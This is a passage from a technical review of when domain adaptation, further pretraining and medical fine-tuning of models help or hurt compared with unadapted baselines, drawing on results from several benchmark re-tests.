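Which of the first two methods does better depends on the test data. On images similar to the training data, training the whole network did better on five of the six datasets. The exception was DomainNet, where training only the output layer did better by 89.4% to 84.5%, and its lead grew to 24 points on the other styles. Across the six datasets, training the whole network averaged about seven points less than training only the output layer on images that differed from the training data. It still averaged less, 61.3% against 67.1%, when the researchers used the shifted test data to choose the learning rate and the stopping point. Training the whole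 network did better on the two test sets that closely resembled the training data, and it can also do better when the pretrained features are poor.

Both methods adapt the network, so these figures show that full fine-tuning can be the worse way to adapt, but not whether it is worse than leaving a working model unchanged. The explanation also doesn't apply directly to further pretraining of language models. A model that continues to predict words keeps its existing output layer, so any harm must have another cause.

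### Further pretraining on domain text

In 2020, further pretraining looked reliably helpful. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, started from RoBERTa, a language model that had learned to fill in hidden words in 160 GB of general English text. They continued this training on text from one of four domains and then fine-tuned the model on two labelled tasks from the same domain. Their baseline was RoBERTa with the same fine-tuning but no further pretraining. As a control, they also tried pretraining on text from an unrelated domain. The scores are F1, which combines how many of the right items a model finds with how many of its answers are right:

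| Task | Baseline | Relevant text | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical: chemicals and proteins | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| Biomedical: parts of an abstract | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
| Computer science: purpose of citations | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
| Computer science: relations between terms | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| News: partisan articles | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 |
| News: topics | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
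| Reviews: helpfulness | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Reviews: positive or negative | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 |

Further pretraining on relevant text raised seven of the eight scores and left the other unchanged. The gains were generally larger for biomedical and computer science papers, whose vocabulary overlapped least with RoBERTa's original training text. Some of the differences are uncertain. The citation task has only 139 test examples, and its baseline score had a standard deviation of 5.8 points across five runs. The partisan-news task has 65 test articles, and its 1.6-point gain is well within the variation between runs.

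Pretraining on unrelated text lowered five scores below the base model's, which is negative transfer. The score on partisan news fell by about ten points after pretraining on computer science papers. These drops also show that more training alone doesn't explain the gains in the middle column. But the two computer science scores rose after pretraining on news, so apparently unrelated text can sometimes help.

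A target-only baseline in this setting is a model trained from scratch on domain text. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) describes a long debate over whether this works better than further pretraining a general model. The developers of PubMedBERT, a biomedical model trained from scratch, argued that a general model's vocabulary is the main obstacle to further pretraining. For French medical text, though, further pretraining gave competitive results with less data and at a fraction of the cost.

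### Training on another task first

Engineers sometimes fine-tune a model on a large labelled intermediate task before fine-tuning it on the smaller target task they care about. In *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020) tested 11 intermediate tasks with 10 target tasks, using a larger version of RoBERTa. They compared the results with those of the same model fine-tuned directly on the target task.

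The average score over three runs fell below the baseline in 62 of the 110 combinations, and by at least a point in 50 of these. The effect depended heavily on the intermediate task. Training on Cosmos QA, a set of questions about the causes and effects of everyday events, raised the ten target scores by 2.6 points on average. Training to label words with detailed grammatical categories lowered them by 9.9. Training on 364,000 examples to judge whether two questions mean the same thing lowered them by 7.1, so a large dataset did not prevent harm.

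Pruksachatkun and colleagues suspect that training on the intermediate task made models forget something the target tasks needed. Models that did badly on the target tasks also tended to do badly at spotting scrambled or altered sentences, a skill close to RoBERTa's original training. This correlation came almost entirely from the cases of negative transfer, which is consistent with forgetting but doesn't prove it. Some training runs also failed outright, which made a few of the average losses larger.

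### Medical language models against their own bases

By 2024, the release of a strong general model usually led to a medical version. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical language models, each with the exact model it was adapted from. An extended study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), covered ten and added questions about real clinical notes.

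The researchers chose a prompt for each model separately. They generated ten random prompt layouts, added a standard one, and drew ten sets of three worked examples. They tried all 110 combinations on validation questions and used the best one for the test. When a medical model came with a recommended layout, they kept it and searched only over the examples. This narrower search may have slightly favoured the base models.

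To judge each result, they resampled the test questions 10,000 times and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy. A medical model wins if the whole interval lies above zero, loses if it lies below, and otherwise ties. The table gives the share of model and dataset combinations in the extended study, in per cent:

| Questions | Setting | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
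| Medical knowledge | Prompt without examples | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Medical knowledge | Prompt with three examples | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Clinical notes | Prompt without examples | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Clinical notes | Prompt with three examples | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Medical knowledge | After fine-tuning | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0 |
| Clinical notes | After fine-tuning | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |

With prompting alone, losses outnumbered wins in every setting. The highest loss rate, 56.7%, comes from only 30 comparisons (ten models on three datasets), with 17 losses and 8 wins. Results also varied widely between models. BioMistral-7B never lost to its base on medical knowledge and won 46.2% of the time with three examples, while BioMedGPT-LM-7B lost 92.3% of the time in the same setting.

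Some of the losses came from the form of the answers. In the main test, the models wrote freely, and a reply that named two options counted as wrong. In another version, they could answer only with an option's letter. On medical-knowledge questions asked without examples, this reduced losses from 34.8% to 14.6% and raised wins from 9.0% to 16.9%. In the main test, BioMedGPT-LM-7B lost on all eight clinical-note datasets without examples, often because it refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant. When it could give only a letter, it won on half of them. The original losses are still real, because a user would have received the bad replies, but they don't necessarily mean that the model knew less medicine than its base.

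The choice of prompt can reverse the conclusion. Jeong and colleagues repeated the comparison using the prompt that worked best for the medical model, gave the base model the same prompt, and counted any difference in accuracy as a win or a loss. The medical models' win rate on medical knowledge, with no examples in the prompt, rose from 9.0% to 74.2%. That rise reflects both the prompt choice and the scoring rule, but the prompt alone can have a large effect. With three examples, and with confidence intervals still used to decide wins and losses, changing the prompt took Clinical-Camel-70B from no wins and 36.4% losses to 54.5% wins and no losses. On one dataset, the best prompt formats for the medical model and the base model differed mainly in whether asterisks or hash marks set off the word "Question".

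The medical models did better after fine-tuning. On medical knowledge, they never lost and won about half the time, although the average gain was only 1.6 points. Further pretraining gave them a slightly better starting point for learning exam-style questions, but it had little effect on work with clinical notes, where nearly all the comparisons were ties. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the base models had already learned from much of the same material, since common pretraining collections include papers from PubMed, the main source of text for most of the medical models.

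### Newer medical models

The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024, and some newer ones have clearer gains. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, tested 61 models on a large set of medical benchmarks, including six recent medical models. They score each model by a weighted average of its win rate against the others, from 0 to 1. On tasks with checkable answers, the results were:

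| Medical model | Its base | Medical | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.378 | 0.321 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.502 | 0.461 |
| AntAngelMed 100B | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Baichuan-M2 | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.552 | 0.500 |
| Baichuan-M3 | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.598 | 0.603 |

The two MedGemma results are good evidence that medical training can help, but the others are harder to interpret. In another table in the same paper, AntAngelMed scores 0.489 and its base 0.487, which would be almost no gain. Baichuan-M2 writes out its reasoning before it answers and its base doesn't, so the medical content may not have caused the difference. Baichuan-M3 scored slightly below its base on these tasks but well above it on open-ended ones (0.568 to 0.516). The abstract includes only the general finding that medical models outperform their general counterparts.

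Warner and colleagues used one prompt per benchmark for all models, so the comparison doesn't fully meet the standard of equally good prompts. But they noticed that medical models were more likely to ignore formatting instructions, so they wrote a grader that accepts a letter, the text of the answer, or both. The grader may partly explain why their results are more favourable than those of Jeong and colleagues, as may the newer models and their more varied training.

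Further pretraining has also helped in German medicine. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, filtered 7.3 million medical documents from a collection of German web pages and continued the pretraining of three models on them. They then merged each adapted model with its original by blending the two sets of weights, to restore some of the ability to follow instructions that the extra pretraining had weakened. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of German medical questions, in per cent:

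| Model | Original | After further pretraining | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 |

All three improved, the two smaller models by much more than the standard error of about 1.7 points on each score. The merged models also had new faults, such as mixing languages and writing too much, that wouldn't show up in multiple-choice accuracy.

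BioMistral, the most consistent of the medical models on English exam-style questions, scored only 43.6% on the German ones, or 48.2% after merging. Its developers had trained it mainly on English papers. The unadapted Mistral 7B scored higher, but it is a later version than the one BioMistral was built on, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the English training.

### When two measures disagree about the target

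A model can gain on one measure of medical skill and lose on another. In a second study, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining eight Qwen models on German medical text and tested each at 18 points during training. They used multiple-choice questions, a language model that judged which of two answers was better, and HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians.

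By the end of training, the judge preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's for seven of the eight models. On HealthBench, only two of the eight finished above their originals, and four finished below. Three of those four (Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 4B) had improved according to the judge, so a developer who relied on it would call these adaptations successful even though they count as negative transfer under the physicians' criteria.

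The disagreement may arise because the two measures improved at different speeds. The judge's preference typically reached 90% of its final gain after 1.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 3.5 billion for multiple-choice accuracy. In separate ratings, clarity and helpfulness levelled off early, while factual accuracy continued to rise. Models may therefore learn to write like doctors before they learn much medicine. The difference between 1.7 and 3.5 billion tokens was not statistically significant (p = 0.06, with six models).

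The HealthBench losses are also uncertain, because the test had only 180 conversations, most of them machine-translated, and the scores were low throughout. The researchers found no serious forgetting on general German benchmarks, so if the HealthBench losses are real, they are a case of negative transfer that a check for forgetting would not detect.

Medical fine-tuning may weaken a model's grasp of medical vocabulary. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared UltraMedical, a medical model from the Llama-3.1-8B family, with its general counterpart on two tests of medical jargon. UltraMedical did worse on both and was more overconfident. An analysis of the network's components suggested that the medical training had put too much weight on a few components that respond to jargon, rather than reorganising the model's knowledge of it. Because the comparison covers only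 one pair of models, it shows that such a loss can happen, but not how often.

Nearly all of these tests use exam questions or written scenarios. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) notes that there is still no conclusive evidence that medical models consistently do better than general ones in everyday clinical practice.

### Law, finance and other languages

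Careful comparisons are rarer outside medicine, and most are favourable. Doll and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Malaquias Junior and colleagues, who continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models on Portuguese legal, medical and accounting text. The specialised models beat their general counterparts at every size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The study measured how well the models predicted the answers to multiple-choice questions and didn't test longer writing.

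*Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuned models outperformed untuned ones at classifying financial text. *Exploring Large Language Models for Financial Applications* (2025) says finance models often beat GPT-4 at tasks such as judging the sentiment of financial news. That may well be true, but those models aren't built on GPT-4, so the comparison can't separate the effect of financial training from other differences.

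*Multilingual BERT language model for medical tasks* (2025) describes a model for Arabic, a language with less text available, that was pretrained on a small biomedical collection. It found named entities in text better than a multilingual model and general Arabic models did. Small collections can therefore be useful, but success in one language is weak evidence about the many others that nobody has tested.

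### Whether better base models leave less to gain

Several of these studies suggest that adaptation adds less to a stronger base model. In the fine-tuning tests by Jeong and colleagues, three medical models built on Llama 2 each beat their bases on three of the four medical-knowledge datasets. The two built on the newer Llama 3 did so on two datasets and one. This is weak evidence, because there were only four datasets and a fourth model built on Llama 2 never beat its base. In the first German study, further pretraining added 6.6 points to the weakest model and 1.6 to the strongest. The second study found smaller improvements in answer quality for Qwen3 than for the older Qwen2.5.

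Malaquias Junior and colleagues expected larger models to gain less from specialisation, but found that, for the same amount of computing, the advantage of their specialised models grew with size. Model size and quality are hard to separate in the German comparison, because the strongest model was also more than three times as large as the others. How unfamiliar the text is to the model may matter more than size or quality. A general model has probably been trained on many English medical papers but on less Portuguese accounting text, which would fit the larger gains that Gururangan and colleagues found for unfamiliar domains.

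Even when adaptation improves a model, a newer general model may outperform it. In *Medmarks*, Baichuan-M2 improved on its base, but the newer general model Qwen3 30B-A3B scored slightly higher on tasks with checkable answers (0.559 to 0.552). Baichuan-M2 stayed ahead on open-ended tasks (0.476 to 0.413). In finance, *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well models find errors in documents. Two specialised models, Fin-R1 and Dianjin-R1-7B, scored well below the general models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which reached 40.0% and 43.2%. The paper concludes that the base model largely limits what fine-tuning can achieve. The comparison with Qwen3 isn't enough to show this, or to show that the financial training did harm, because the specialised models didn't start from Qwen3. But a bank using either specialised model for this task would have done better to switch to one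 of the Qwen3 models.

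## How often adaptation hurts when methods are re-tested on equal terms

The losses described so far come from separate experiments with different networks, data and amounts of tuning, so they don't show how often adaptation hurts. Papers that introduce new methods don't show this either, since they often take older methods' scores from earlier publications. Estimating the rate requires a re-test in which one team runs many methods with the same network, data and amount of tuning, alongside the source-only model.

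### A re-test on nineteen image pairs

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, re-tested image classification methods on equal terms. They took methods from 20 papers, added a few simple older ones and combined several with DANN, which gave 29 rows of results. They used 19 source-target pairs: the six in Office-31, the twelve in Office-Home, and MNIST→MNIST-M.

On Office-31 and Office-Home, the team started every run from a ResNet-50 pretrained on general images, which they had fine-tuned on the source. This network is also the source-only model, so any difference comes from the adaptation. For each method and pair, they tried 100 random settings, trained four more models with the best setting, and averaged the five results. They ran the search twice, using features from a different layer each time, and kept the better settings.

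The researchers used oracle validation, as did most of the published code they checked. They chose settings using the labels of 80% of the target images and measured accuracy on the other 20%. A real user couldn't do this, so the results are close to the best each method could achieve within the search. A method that still scores below the source-only model has failed under very favourable conditions.

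The re-test greatly reduced the apparent benefit of adaptation. In papers from 2021, the best method's lead over the source-only model averaged 32.5 points on the Office-Home pair where it was largest. The largest lead in the re-test was 12.7 points, on A→C, where accuracy rose from 43.3% to 56.0%. On Office-31, the largest lead fell from 26.5 points to 16.4. (The pair with the largest lead need not be the same in the papers and the re-test.)

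The table shows percentage accuracy on Office-31 for five of the 29 methods. MCC trains the network to confuse classes less often, AFN makes the features larger, and MCD trains two classifiers and uses their disagreements. The last row is a count over all 29 methods.

| | A→W | W→A | A→D | D→A | D→W | W→D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 77.4 | 73.2 | 78.3 | 69.3 | 91.3 | 98.1 | 81.3 |
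| MCC with DANN | 93.8 | 76.1 | 93.1 | 73.2 | 96.7 | 99.4 | 88.7 |
| DANN | 91.7 | 73.5 | 87.5 | 71.8 | 96.3 | 99.4 | 86.7 |
| AFN | 85.8 | 69.6 | 88.6 | 69.6 | 96.8 | 99.4 | 85.0 |
| MCD | 86.5 | 69.1 | 86.6 | 68.2 | 96.8 | 98.7 | 84.3 |
| ADDA | 73.7 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 64.5 | 89.1 | 93.2 | 76.2 |
| Methods below source-only | 1 | 20 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

On W→A, 20 of the 29 methods did worse than the source-only model, while only one did on A→W, which uses the same two domains in the other direction. Some of the W→A losses are tiny, and the test set is only a fifth of a small dataset, but 16 of the 20 methods lost at least a point.

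### What the average column conceals

Only two of the 29 methods fall below the source-only model in the Office-31 average, but that average can hide losses on individual pairs. MCD's average is 3.0 points above the source-only model's. It gained 8.3 points on A→D and 9.1 on A→W, which more than made up for losing 1.1 on D→A and 4.1 on W→A. Someone adapting from labelled webcam pictures to unlabelled Amazon ones would lose 4.1 points despite the higher average.

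On Office-Home, 92 of the 348 results (29 methods on twelve pairs) are below the source-only model, 65 of them by at least a point. The losses are again uneven, with 17 on A→R and 16 on C→P but only two on R→C.

Seven methods have a lower Office-Home average than the source-only model. Another twelve have a higher average but lose to it on at least one pair. CORAL, for example, averages 63.2% against the source-only model's 62.6%, but loses on five of the twelve pairs. These twelve methods account for 30 of the 92 losses, and a reader could not find those 30 from the averages alone.

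Across all 19 pairs, 123 of 551 results (about 22%) are below the source-only model. This share depends heavily on which methods and pairs the team included, so it isn't the probability that a given user will see negative transfer. Six of the 29 rows, including MCC, never fall below the source-only model.

Doing well on one benchmark is a poor predictor of doing well on another. MCC had the best average on Office-Home, 69.8%, but reached only 63.1% on MNIST→MNIST-M, where the source-only model scored 57.7%. STAR scored 95.0% on MNIST→MNIST-M but lost on all twelve Office-Home pairs. Newer methods weren't reliably better either. Plain entropy minimisation, which dates from 2005, averaged 66.7% on Office-Home, ahead of the more elaborate CDAN at 66.0%.

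### Why published gains were larger

The baseline is part of the explanation. In *UDA-Bench*, Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024) switched off the adaptation in the published code for several methods and trained on the source data alone. Accuracy still varied considerably between codebases, even though nothing specific to the methods was left. One codebase had a deeper classifier, another applied stronger distortions to the source images, and a third averaged its predictions over ten crops of each test image. If a paper compares its own method with a source-only score from elsewhere, the effect of such choices can be mistaken for a benefit of adaptation.

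The choice of test images also matters. Papers on Office-Home usually measure accuracy on the same target images that the method adapted to. Musgrave et al. and Kalluri et al. test on target images held out from adaptation, which is closer to practical use, such as a hospital running a classifier on next month's slides.

### Eight datasets from practical applications

Sagawa and colleagues doubted that success on benchmarks like Office-Home would carry over to practical problems, so they ran more than 600 experiments, testing several methods on eight datasets from applications such as wildlife monitoring and drug discovery. For each method and dataset, they tried ten random configurations, leaving the pretraining settings at their defaults. They chose one configuration using labelled data from separate validation domains, such as a hospital that was neither a source nor the target. A user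 could choose a configuration this way if such a domain were available.

The next table gives their results, and the last row is their check on a standard benchmark. "Plain" means training on the labelled source data only. FixMatch is a pseudo-label method that updates its labels with every batch and distorts the images heavily. "Pretraining" means SwAV for images and filling in hidden words for text. Higher scores are better, but each row has its own measure, so scores are comparable only within a row.

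| Task | Plain | CORAL | DANN | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photos | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| Tumour in tissue patches | 82.0 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| Land use in satellite images | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| Wealth from satellite images | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 | – | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
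| Wheat heads in field photos | 50.5 | – | – | 42.7 | – | 49.3 | – |
| Activity of molecules | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 19.7 | – | 27.5 | – |
| Toxic comments | 66.6 | – | – | 66.9 | – | – | 65.7 |
| Star ratings of reviews | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 52.3 | – | – | 53.9 |
| DomainNet, photos→sketches | 35.9 | 33.6 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 50.2 | 39.7 | 38.2 |

On the eight practical tasks, 30 of the 35 results are worse than those from plain training. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs, particularly for the camera traps and the comments. Others are large, such as DANN's drop of almost eight points on molecules. The only clear gains came from Noisy Student and SwAV, on the tumour patches and land use.

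The size of a loss depends on how carefully the team trained the baseline. On tumour patches, distorting the colours and shapes of the training images raised the score of plain training from 70.8% to 82.0%, without any target data. CORAL's 77.9% is a loss of about four points against the stronger baseline, but it would have looked like a gain of seven points against the weaker one.

The DomainNet row is a check that the code worked. Five of the six methods beat plain training there, FixMatch by more than 14 points. On tumour patches, FixMatch scored 11 points below plain training. Something other than the methods must explain the reversal, but several things differ between the two tests.

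One possible explanation is that the team used target labels to choose the settings for DomainNet, a common practice that they say overestimates real performance. Another is that the starting network was pretrained on general photographs for DomainNet but not for the tumour patches. Pretraining can't fully explain the difference, though, because the networks for camera traps and land use were also pretrained on general photographs, and FixMatch still did worse than plain training on both.

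The data also differ. For camera traps and toxic comments, the unlabelled examples came from additional domains, not the target. Methods such as FixMatch also depend on distortions that leave the label unchanged, which are easy to devise for photographs of objects but not for molecules or text. Several of the practical tasks measure performance on the worst-off group, such as the region with the lowest accuracy, whereas DomainNet uses overall accuracy. The experiments don't separate these causes, but they do show that success on photographs and sketches is weak evidence that a method will work on hospital data.

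The unlabelled land-use images were useful. When Sagawa and colleagues trained on them with their true labels, the score rose from 34.8 to 58.7. The adaptation methods achieved very little of that gain.

### Whether shared settings exaggerate the losses

Musgrave and colleagues used the same optimiser, batch size and learning-rate schedule throughout, and applied one learning rate to every part of the network. This could have put some methods at a disadvantage because, as they acknowledge, some may need different settings to reach their full potential.

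STAR, ADDA and SymNets look undertuned. They account for 33 of the 92 losses on Office-Home, and SymNets falls 21 points below the source-only model on C→P. A competent user would very likely get better results. But excluding these three methods only lowers the share of results below the source-only model from 26% to 19% (59 of 312), so undertuning of a few methods can't explain most of the losses.

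Sagawa and colleagues searched ten configurations, while Musgrave's team searched at least a hundred. On DomainNet, their version of Pseudo-Label scored 36.1%, compared with 40.6% in earlier work, which they attribute to the tuning, but their FixMatch beat the earlier figure by five points. They also gave the methods that use unlabelled data about twice as much computing as they gave plain training.

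Oracle validation makes the 2021 image results look too good. It uses target labels to choose the best of many settings, which a hospital without those labels can't do, so it hides losses that a real user would have suffered. Nobody has measured whether this effect is larger than that of shared settings, which probably make the same results look somewhat too bad.

### When the label mix changes too

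Most standard benchmarks have nearly the same label frequencies in source and target. In theory, feature matching should have trouble when these frequencies differ. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested in *RLSbench* whether other families of methods have the same weakness. They started with 56 source-target pairs from 14 datasets of images, text and tables, including tumour patches. They made ten versions of each pair, two with the original label mix and eight with the target resampled to change the mix, at four levels of severity. They tested 13 methods on the resulting 560 pairs, using accuracy on held-out source data to decide when to stop training.

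When the label mix changed little or not at all, the methods often beat the source-only model. At the most severe level of change, all the popular methods except Noisy Student typically did worse than that model, including pseudo-label methods, test-time methods and adversarial methods such as DANN. IW-DANN, which was designed for changing label frequencies, also often did worse than the source-only model.

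Two corrections restored most of the benefit. The first resamples the training data so that every class is equally common, using pseudo-labels for the target. The second adjusts the finished classifier to an estimate of the target's label mix. If $f_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$ and $\hat p_T(j)$ the estimated share of that class in the target, the new prediction is

$$f'_j = \frac{\hat p_T(j)\, f_j}{\sum_k \hat p_T(k)\, f_k}$$

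If the classifier gives a patch a 40% probability of tumour, and 90% of target patches contain tumour, multiplying each class's probability by its share of target patches gives 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for tumour and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for normal. The corrected probability of tumour is then 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or 86%. Together, the corrections often raised scores by 2 to 10 points when the label mix changed a lot, and lowered them by less than half a point when it stayed the same.

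Some of the losses in other benchmarks may therefore be avoidable with a simple fix. However, the estimate of the label mix assumes that each class looks the same in both domains, and Garg and colleagues deliberately chose data where this is only roughly true. The corrections still worked well in their tests, though no single method was consistently best.

### Text, tables and sensor data

*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) re-tested 20 "shallow" methods, which adapt fixed features without training a deep network. It used 51 source-target pairs from eight real datasets, including product reviews, phishing websites and brain signals, and tuned every method without target labels.

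They also built artificial data with a known type of shift. One method, MapOT, moves the source points onto the target points at the lowest total cost. It raised accuracy from 66% to 82% when the appearance of the classes changed, but lowered it from 85% to 57% when only the label frequencies changed, because it had to move some points onto examples of another class. A user with unlabelled data often can't tell which case applies.

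On the real datasets, 76 of the 153 dataset averages in their table are below the source-only model's, though many by only a point or two. Only CORAL and a linear relative of MapOT never fell below it. Both make simple adjustments to the data as a whole, which limits the damage they can do. Even these figures are slightly optimistic, because the team chose the tuning rule for each method that had worked best on the targets overall.

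*ADATIME* (Ragab, Eldele and colleagues, 2022) compared 11 methods on data such as motion sensor and sleep recordings, using the same networks and training procedure. Methods from image research were competitive with ones designed for time series, provided the team chose each method's settings carefully. Earlier papers had often used different networks for different methods, so some of the specialised methods' advantage may have come from the network.

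### Stronger networks raise the baseline

The 2021 re-tests used networks that are now old, and newer ones perform better on a new domain before any adaptation. On DomainNet's photograph-to-clip-art task, Kalluri and colleagues found that source-only accuracy rose from 44.9% with a ResNet-50 to 55.5% with Swin, a vision transformer of similar size. That is higher than the 54.5% that the best published adaptation method achieved with a ResNet-50. *Consistent Assistant Domains Transformer for Source-free Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports a similar rise across DomainNet, from 58.1% with a ResNet-50 to 65.2% with a larger transformer.

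Adaptation then adds less. On that clip-art pair, the best method improved on the source-only model by a relative 20% (about nine points) with the ResNet-50 and 7% (about four points) with Swin. The ranking of the methods also changed, and some older, simpler methods matched or beat newer ones.

Most methods still beat the source-only model in these tests, a better record than in the 2021 re-tests. Kalluri and colleagues kept the adaptation settings each method's developers recommended, so undertuning is less of a worry. But the developers may have chosen these settings using target labels from the same benchmarks, and it isn't clear how well the settings would work on new data.

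Some old benchmarks have also become too easy to be very informative. Li and colleagues describe Office-31 as saturated, and their CLIP-based method averages 93.0% on it.

### Benchmarks from 2026

Re-tests from 2026 still find that adaptation can hurt performance, mostly on data that the methods' developers didn't have in mind. Several of these re-tests still use ResNets, so they don't show how often adaptation harms current networks.

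In *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification*, Büyükbaş, Aptoula and colleagues (2026) modified four source-free methods that normally assign one label per image so that they could assign several, such as "trees" and "buildings" for an aerial photograph. They ran the methods on a ResNet-101. The scores below are mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks correct labels above incorrect ones. UCM and AID contain aerial photographs, and VOC contains ordinary ones. In the last pair, models are adapted from clear street scenes to the same scenes with artificial fog.

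| | UCM→AID | AID→UCM | VOC→Clipart | Clipart→VOC | Clear→Foggy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 52.3 | 54.2 | 39.8 | 55.5 | 55.9 | 51.5 |
| SHOT | 53.6 | 44.7 | 45.1 | 61.6 | 52.7 | 51.5 |
| NVC-LLN | 56.5 | 53.6 | 40.9 | 68.5 | 51.5 | 54.2 |
| AC-SFDA | 54.1 | 53.2 | 40.3 | 60.5 | 55.5 | 52.7 |
| UCON | 36.8 | 21.5 | 14.9 | 18.4 | 49.3 | 28.2 |

SHOT's average matches the source-only model's to two decimal places, although SHOT gained about six points on Clipart→VOC and lost almost ten on AID→UCM. None of the four methods beat the source-only model on AID→UCM or on the foggy scenes. Büyükbaş and colleagues point out that the gains and losses cancel in the average, and warn that a user couldn't know in advance whether adaptation would help or hurt on their own pair of domains.

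Their own method, MPACT, beat the source-only model on all five pairs, but they designed it for this setting and had to convert the other four methods to fit. They gave three of those four a common learning rate, although in the original papers the main part of the network was trained two to ten times more slowly than the classifier. Undertuning is therefore a stronger objection here than to the 2021 image re-test, and UCON's collapse is weak evidence of how it performs on the single-label images it was built for.

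Topf, Sanchez-Fernandez and Klambauer (2026), in *BatchBench*, tested adaptation methods on microscope images of cells treated with one of 2,000 chemical compounds. The model has to identify the compound in images from four laboratories it has never seen. A ResNet-18 without adaptation got 17.5% right, DANN 17.0% and deep CORAL 20.1%. The difference between DANN and the unadapted network is well within the variation between runs. Methods that adjusted the network to the new laboratories' images did better. Recalculating the normalisation statistics gave 24.4%, and Tent gave 24.9%.

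DANN matched features across the training laboratories and, unlike Tent, used no images from the new ones. The comparison shows that this matching didn't help with new laboratories, which isn't quite the same as a failure to adapt to a target.

The overall score also does not show where the errors are. DANN and the unadapted network both identified 46.5% of images for the eight control compounds, which have thousands of training images each. On 293 compounds from a drug-target collection, accuracy fell from 1.2% with the unadapted network to 0.3% with DANN. Both figures are very low and vary between runs, but a drug researcher would care more about those compounds than about the controls. A strong general model could not take over the task. Claude Opus 5.5, which had no training on it, identified 41 of 46,150 images, little better than chance.

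Sharma and Sharma (2026) found the reverse order of methods in *MASH-Bench*, which combines four databases of mass shootings and sorts incidents by the number of victims. On the largest database, DANN's recall for the most severe incidents was 28 percentage points higher than the unadapted baseline's, while CORAL found none of them. But only 2 or 11 of the database's 6,162 incidents belong to that class, depending on the definition, and nearly all the incidents flagged as most severe were false alarms. DANN also used a neural network where the baseline used decision trees, so the gain may not come from adaptation.

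Adaptation can also help in every case tested. In *Graph Domain Adaptation Does Not End with Representation Learning* (2026), which studies networks of connected items, two existing adaptation methods beat the source-only model on all 16 pairs. On the hardest pair, the score rose from 22.0 to 30.9 with one method and 40.6 with the other. The paper proposes a different method, so there was no obvious reason to favour these two.

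Some new comparisons leave out the source-only model. In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) trained ten adaptation methods for brain scans and chest X-rays and studied how a hospital could choose among them without target labels. Their main results compare the chosen models with the best available adapted model but include no unadapted model, so a hospital can't tell from them whether it would have done better without adaptation.

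## What published adaptation studies say about their own failures

Re-tests show that adaptation often makes a model worse on some source-target pairs. Papers that introduce new methods show similar losses, sometimes in a results table without comment. The main attempt to check how papers deal with these losses comes from natural language processing. In *Adapting to the Long Tail*, Naik, Lehman and Rosé (2022) examined 100 papers on domain adaptation and transfer learning and concluded that many do not analyse their failures.

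### Choosing and coding 100 papers

Naik and colleagues took the 25,141 abstracts from nine leading language-processing venues in the December 2020 release of a large database of research papers. Of these, 382 contained the term "domain adaptation" or "transfer learning". The team manually removed papers that weren't about language understanding, such as work on machine translation, which left 266. The final sample consists of all 23 papers with at least 100 citations and 77 drawn at random from the others that had been cited at least once.

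A keyword search misses papers that use other words, so the team also followed citations and looked for similar abstracts, which turned up 232 more papers. On a map that groups similar abstracts, these papers were mixed in with the original ones, so the search probably didn't miss a whole topic. The citation rules are a bigger worry, because they would make papers about failures look rarer than they are if such papers attract fewer citations.

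For each paper, the team recorded the tasks, domains, underlying model, adaptation methods, baselines, setting (such as whether target labels were available) and a summary of the results. The summary includes differences between source-target pairs, but the team did not separately record whether the paper explains a loss.

### What the audit found about failures

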